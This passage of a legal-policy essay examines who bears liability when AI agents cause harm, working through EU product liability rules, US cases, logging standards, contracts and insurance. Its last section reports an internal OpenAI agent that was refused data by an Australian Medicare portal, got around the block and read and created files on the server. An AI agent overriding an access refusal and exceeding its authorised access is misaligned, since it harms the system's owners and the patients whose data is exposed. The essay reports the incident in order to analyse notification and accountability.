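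An examiner could, however, tell the lender how far to trust its reasoning summaries. Suppose, using invented figures, that the examiner ran 1,000 artificial loan files in which changing the address had changed the result. The raw trace gave the address as a reason in 300 cases, and the summary in 120. The lender would learn that its summaries leave out the address in 88% of cases where it changed the result. The developer would learn that 700 of those 880 omissions began in the trace and that the summarising model caused the other 180, a distinction no deployer of a closed model could make.

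Before relying on such a result, the lender should check that the examiner tested the same model version and summariser, with similar reasoning settings and on similar work. A test on English programming tasks would be weak evidence of how the model handles German loan applications. The lender should also check what the examiner could not see. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters less to a lender, which uses a released model, than to someone worried about what happens inside the company.

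In a dispute over a single refusal, the lender would need a different service. With the lender's permission, an examiner could decrypt the trace of that refusal inside the developer's systems and report the relevant passage to the data protection authority or the court. This would resemble how the CJEU handles trade secrets, and it would not expose the developer's other traces. The examiner would still have to compare the passage with the lender's reruns, because even the full trace may give the wrong reason.

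## Who pays when neither legibility nor its substitutes prevented the harm?

Tests and examiners will not prevent all harm, and the injured person then has to prove a case from records that other people hold. New EU rules for products marketed from December 2026 let courts count missing or unreadable records against a manufacturer, but only in claims for injury, damaged property or lost data. People who suffer other losses, such as an unfair refusal of credit, have to rely on other laws. Contracts and insurance then largely determine which company bears the cost.

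### How opacity defeats a claim

In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her loss. In a product liability claim, she usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If the claim involves an AI agent, the best evidence may be a trace that the developer withholds or a log that the deployer deleted, or it may never have been recorded.

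Suppose a fault in an agent delays 40 patients' treatment in a year, and staff mistakes delay another 60. If no record shows what caused each delay, each patient can show only a 40% chance that the agent caused theirs. A court that asks whether the agent was more likely than not the cause would reject all 100 claims against its manufacturer, including the 40 valid ones. The manufacturer therefore gains from having no records, unless the law makes missing records costly.

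### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care. It covers software, including software used over the internet. The preamble, in *Liability for defective products* (2024), adds that providers of AI systems, as the AI Act defines them, count as manufacturers.

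A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells another firm's product under its own name, develops a product for its own use, or substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training a bought-in AI system on one's own data could be such a modification. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, which probably covers the developer of a model inside an app. Volunteers who publish free and open-source software are exempt, but a company that builds their software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

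People, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. The refused applicant in Vienna and the seller Samir would therefore get nothing under the Directive, and neither would Marta if her agent overpaid for a laptop.

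The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older agents stay under the previous rules unless an update substantially modifies them, in which case the update counts as a new release.

Each member state must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. The firm knew of no public progress in five others, including Spain and Portugal. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

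### One claim, step by step

Suppose Jonas, a patient in Hamburg, has a knee operation in the spring of 2027. A week later he writes to his clinic that the knee is hot and swollen and that he has a fever. The AI agent that sorts the clinic's messages marks his as routine. By the time a doctor reads it four days later, an infection has spread, and Jonas needs two more operations. A German software firm launched the agent under its own name in January 2027. The agent runs on a closed model from an American developer.

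Jonas can sue the firm as the manufacturer. He can also sue the developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The clinic only used the agent, so he would have to sue it under other German law, for example for careless treatment. Carelessness by the clinic would not reduce what the manufacturers owe him.

Jonas first has to make his claim plausible. His message, the time the doctor opened it and a medical expert's opinion that the symptoms were urgent would probably be enough. The court can then order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's log, its reasoning trace and earlier complaints. It can require them to present this evidence in a form Jonas can understand and restrict who sees any trade secrets. His position then depends on the state of the records.

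| State of the records | What Jonas can rely on |
|---|---|
| Complete and readable | The records themselves |
| A defendant has them but fails to disclose them | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| The developer has the trace, and Jonas sued only the firm | A German court can order disclosure, but a refusal creates no presumption |
| None exist, although the law required the agent to be able to keep a log | The court presumes that the product was defective |
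| Disclosed, but too complex to prove the case | The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, if he shows that what it presumes is likely |

Jonas has a good reason to sue both companies, as the third row shows. If he left the developer out of the case, it could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, but as a defendant it would have to disclose relevant evidence under the court's protection or face the presumption. Germany's parliament added disclosure by outsiders late in the process. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that the law professor Gerhard Wagner had doubted at an April hearing that national legislatures could do so. The Directive's preamble suggests that they can, because it lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the Directive does not regulate.

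The presumption for missing logs will help few people at first. The AI Act's logging duties do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, so Jonas could not rely on them in the spring of 2027. Even after they start, a bare log might satisfy them because, as Mahale points out, the Act prescribes minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems.

If the defendants hand over a trace that nobody can follow, Jonas has to show that a defect is likely, but he does not have to explain how the model works. An expert could send the agent 200 invented messages describing similar symptoms. If it marked 36 of them as routine, Jonas would have strong evidence without reading the trace. But the Directive gives no percentage for "likely", so a patient with only a 40% chance of being right might still lose.

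Once Jonas has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. An infection that spreads while a warning goes unread seems typical. The firm can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by proving that the infection had already spread when Jonas wrote. It might also claim that a receptionist had changed the message's priority, but it would need a log to support that, so the gap in the records now weakens the firm's case.

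A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the firm from liability, because under the preamble a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Arguing that the agent had behaved unpredictably would not help either, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm.

Opacity could still support one defence. The defendants escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A developer might argue that the fault lay in reasoning that no existing method could read. That argument should fail here, because anyone could have found the fault by sending test messages, but it might succeed for a rare failure that no reasonable test would reveal. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it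 for most products.

### Losses that the Directive leaves out

A proposed EU law would have helped people with other kinds of loss. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission put forward in 2022, would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. Some recent work still treats the directive as if it were under consideration. Hu and colleagues argued in 2026 that its presumption of fault could not apply to harm that arises from several components together, but EU law contains no such presumption.

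The refused applicant in Vienna can still claim compensation under the GDPR if the lender broke the regulation and caused her damage. The lender avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. She can also claim discrimination because of her ethnic origin, and EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the lender once she establishes facts that suggest it.

Opacity can count against a defendant in discrimination cases too. In Danfoss, a 1989 Danish case, the EU's highest court considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. A similar argument could work against a lender whose agent refuses far more people from one ethnic group, but the applicant would need figures about other people's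 applications, which the lender holds.

### Three theories in American courts

American law has no single answer. Claimants choose among legal theories that suit different defendants. Negligence fits a deployer that ignored its own test results. Product liability fits a developer or a software firm, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over her son's death against the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, but did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

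American claimants can usually demand more documents from their opponents than European claimants can, but they benefit less when records are lost. In US federal courts, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive its opponent of them. A company that routinely deletes traces after 30 days, before anyone has threatened to sue, would probably face no penalty. Under the EU Directive, by contrast, the lack of a legally required logging function can count against a manufacturer whatever its intentions.

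Agency law usually concerns people or companies that act for someone else. American courts generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company is responsible for what its software does. *Mobley v. Workday* raises another possibility, that the software vendor acts as its customers' agent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal court in California held that Workday could plausibly be the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it the task of rejecting candidates. The court contrasted this software with a spreadsheet, which takes no part in the decision. It dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim proceed for a larger group of applicants aged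 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

Mobley's main theory is that the software disproportionately rejected certain groups. He can try to prove this with statistics, without showing intent, so he may not need a trace of any single rejection. Jonas could not do the same, because he has to connect a defect to one injury. The agency theory may also apply more easily to vendors of finished hiring tools than to developers of general-purpose models, who take on no particular task from the employer.

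Since January 2026, California has not allowed a company that developed, modified or used an AI system to defend itself in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of her case.

### Records that could show which component failed

If both companies are liable, Jonas can collect the full sum from either, so he does not need to know exactly which company's work caused his injury. The company that pays him needs that information to recover money from the other. Mahale sets out twelve requirements, grouped into four levels, for records that could settle such a dispute.

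| Level | What the record contains | What it could show about Jonas's message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | General documentation and whatever events the provider chose to log | That the agent handled it |
| 1 | Every step in order, with its type, inputs and outputs | That the model received the word "fever" and returned "routine" |
| 2 | Also the random choices, software versions and outside data behind each step | Whether changing the model's step would have changed the result |
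| 3 | Also links between the companies' records, kept for as long as the technical documentation | An attribution that the other side can check and dispute |

Most existing logging tools reach level 1, according to Mahale, but a court would need level 2 to determine which component changed the outcome. Recording random choices in a reusable form adds no overhead if designers plan for it, but nobody can add it afterwards. Storing the probabilities behind each of the model's choices adds the most overhead of any requirement. No provider has yet tried to meet the full specification.

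Record retention is an obvious weakness. The AI Act will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months. A claim under the Product Liability Directive can start up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The logs showing what happened could therefore be deleted long before a trial, even if the technical documentation is still available.

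Even perfect records may support two answers about which step caused a harm. In Mahale's simulated four-step chain, one method picked the last step that settled the outcome, which was always the final tool call. Another picked the step whose own action made the greatest difference, which was usually an earlier retrieval. The two methods disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. If one company supplied the tool and another the retrieval, each would favour the method that put responsibility on the other company. They would do better to agree in their contract which kind of step an investigator should look for.

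A court must also know which version of the agent was running. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to build, release or run software and AI agents. He found none that by default records a single fingerprint computed from the model version, instructions, tools and settings, which would change if any of them did. Of the 27 platforms for serving models and agents, 16 record version numbers, but these may no longer match what is running. In one system he describes, the release label had been wrong for twelve releases in a row. The firm in Hamburg could present excellent test results and still be unable to prove that they were for the version of the agent that read Jonas's message.

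Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a stricter rule: before an agent makes a lasting change, it must record its claim, the evidence for it, what is missing and a verdict. Under this rule, Jonas's message could not have become "routine" without such a record. Chang and Chang have not yet tested whether the rule improves decisions, and a record the model writes could be as unfaithful as its reasoning trace.

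### Passing the loss on

If the court awards Jonas €200,000 and the software firm pays, the firm may then ask the developer to reimburse it. The Directive leaves this second dispute to national law and reserves its presumptions for people claiming compensation for their own injuries. The firm may therefore have to prove that the model was defective, using a trace that only the developer can read.

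Even if the firm can prove this, the contract may stop it from recovering its full loss. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. If the firm paid €30,000, it would bear at least €170,000 of the loss. The firm may also have agreed to indemnify the developer, which means covering the developer's losses, against claims about its product. The firm may then have to pay even when Jonas sues only the developer. Such terms leave the developer with little financial reason to keep reasoning readable, even where it could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

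The Directive does not let companies use a contract to limit what they owe Jonas. It does let a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier. That protects a start-up that makes one component, but not a small deployer facing a large developer. Reed Smith advises companies to negotiate both indemnities and access to the information they may need to defend a claim. A firm that cannot read its own agent's reasoning may gain more from access to the trace than from a slightly higher cap.

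Insurance may not cover what remains. Verisk, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Many policies also exclude liability a company took on only by contract, which could include its promise to indemnify a developer. An AI exclusion would again raise the question of what caused Jonas's delay, since the insurer would want to blame the agent and the firm would want to blame a receptionist.

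Some insurers sell cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. To set a price and decide whether a claim is valid, they need evidence of how the system normally performs, so a deployer that keeps good records should find cover easier to get.

If the firm is uninsured and goes bankrupt, Jonas can still collect everything from the developer, provided the model was defective. If the fault lay only in the firm's instructions, he may get nothing. The Directive allows member states to compensate people in his position through a fund, preferably without public money. At the German hearing, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations said that lawmakers should, if the need arose, create one modelled on the fund that protects customers of insolvent travel companies.

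### A victim who had to wait for notice

All of these rules depend on the victim knowing what happened and whom to sue. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal had denied the agent some information, and the agent found a way around the block. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

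The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government later released.

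| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
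| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, so it depended on OpenAI to find and report it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and then at least 29 more to send the email. The government then took another nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients could not have protected themselves for nearly three months.

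Even after it received notice, Services Australia depended on OpenAI for information about the intrusion. It could examine its own server, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation. But only OpenAI could search its agents' runs for other intrusions or find out from them why this one had continued after a refusal. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. An outside examiner with access to the original traces could have checked whether that evidence was complete.

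Only people can claim under the EU Directive, so a European agency in the same position would have needed another legal basis to recover the cost of its investigation. A deployer can write a deadline for warnings into its contract with the developer, but an outside victim usually has no such contract, so its right to a prompt warning would have to come from law. That law should also specify whom to notify, since OpenAI's email went to a public inbox for security tips and sat there for almost 36 hours.
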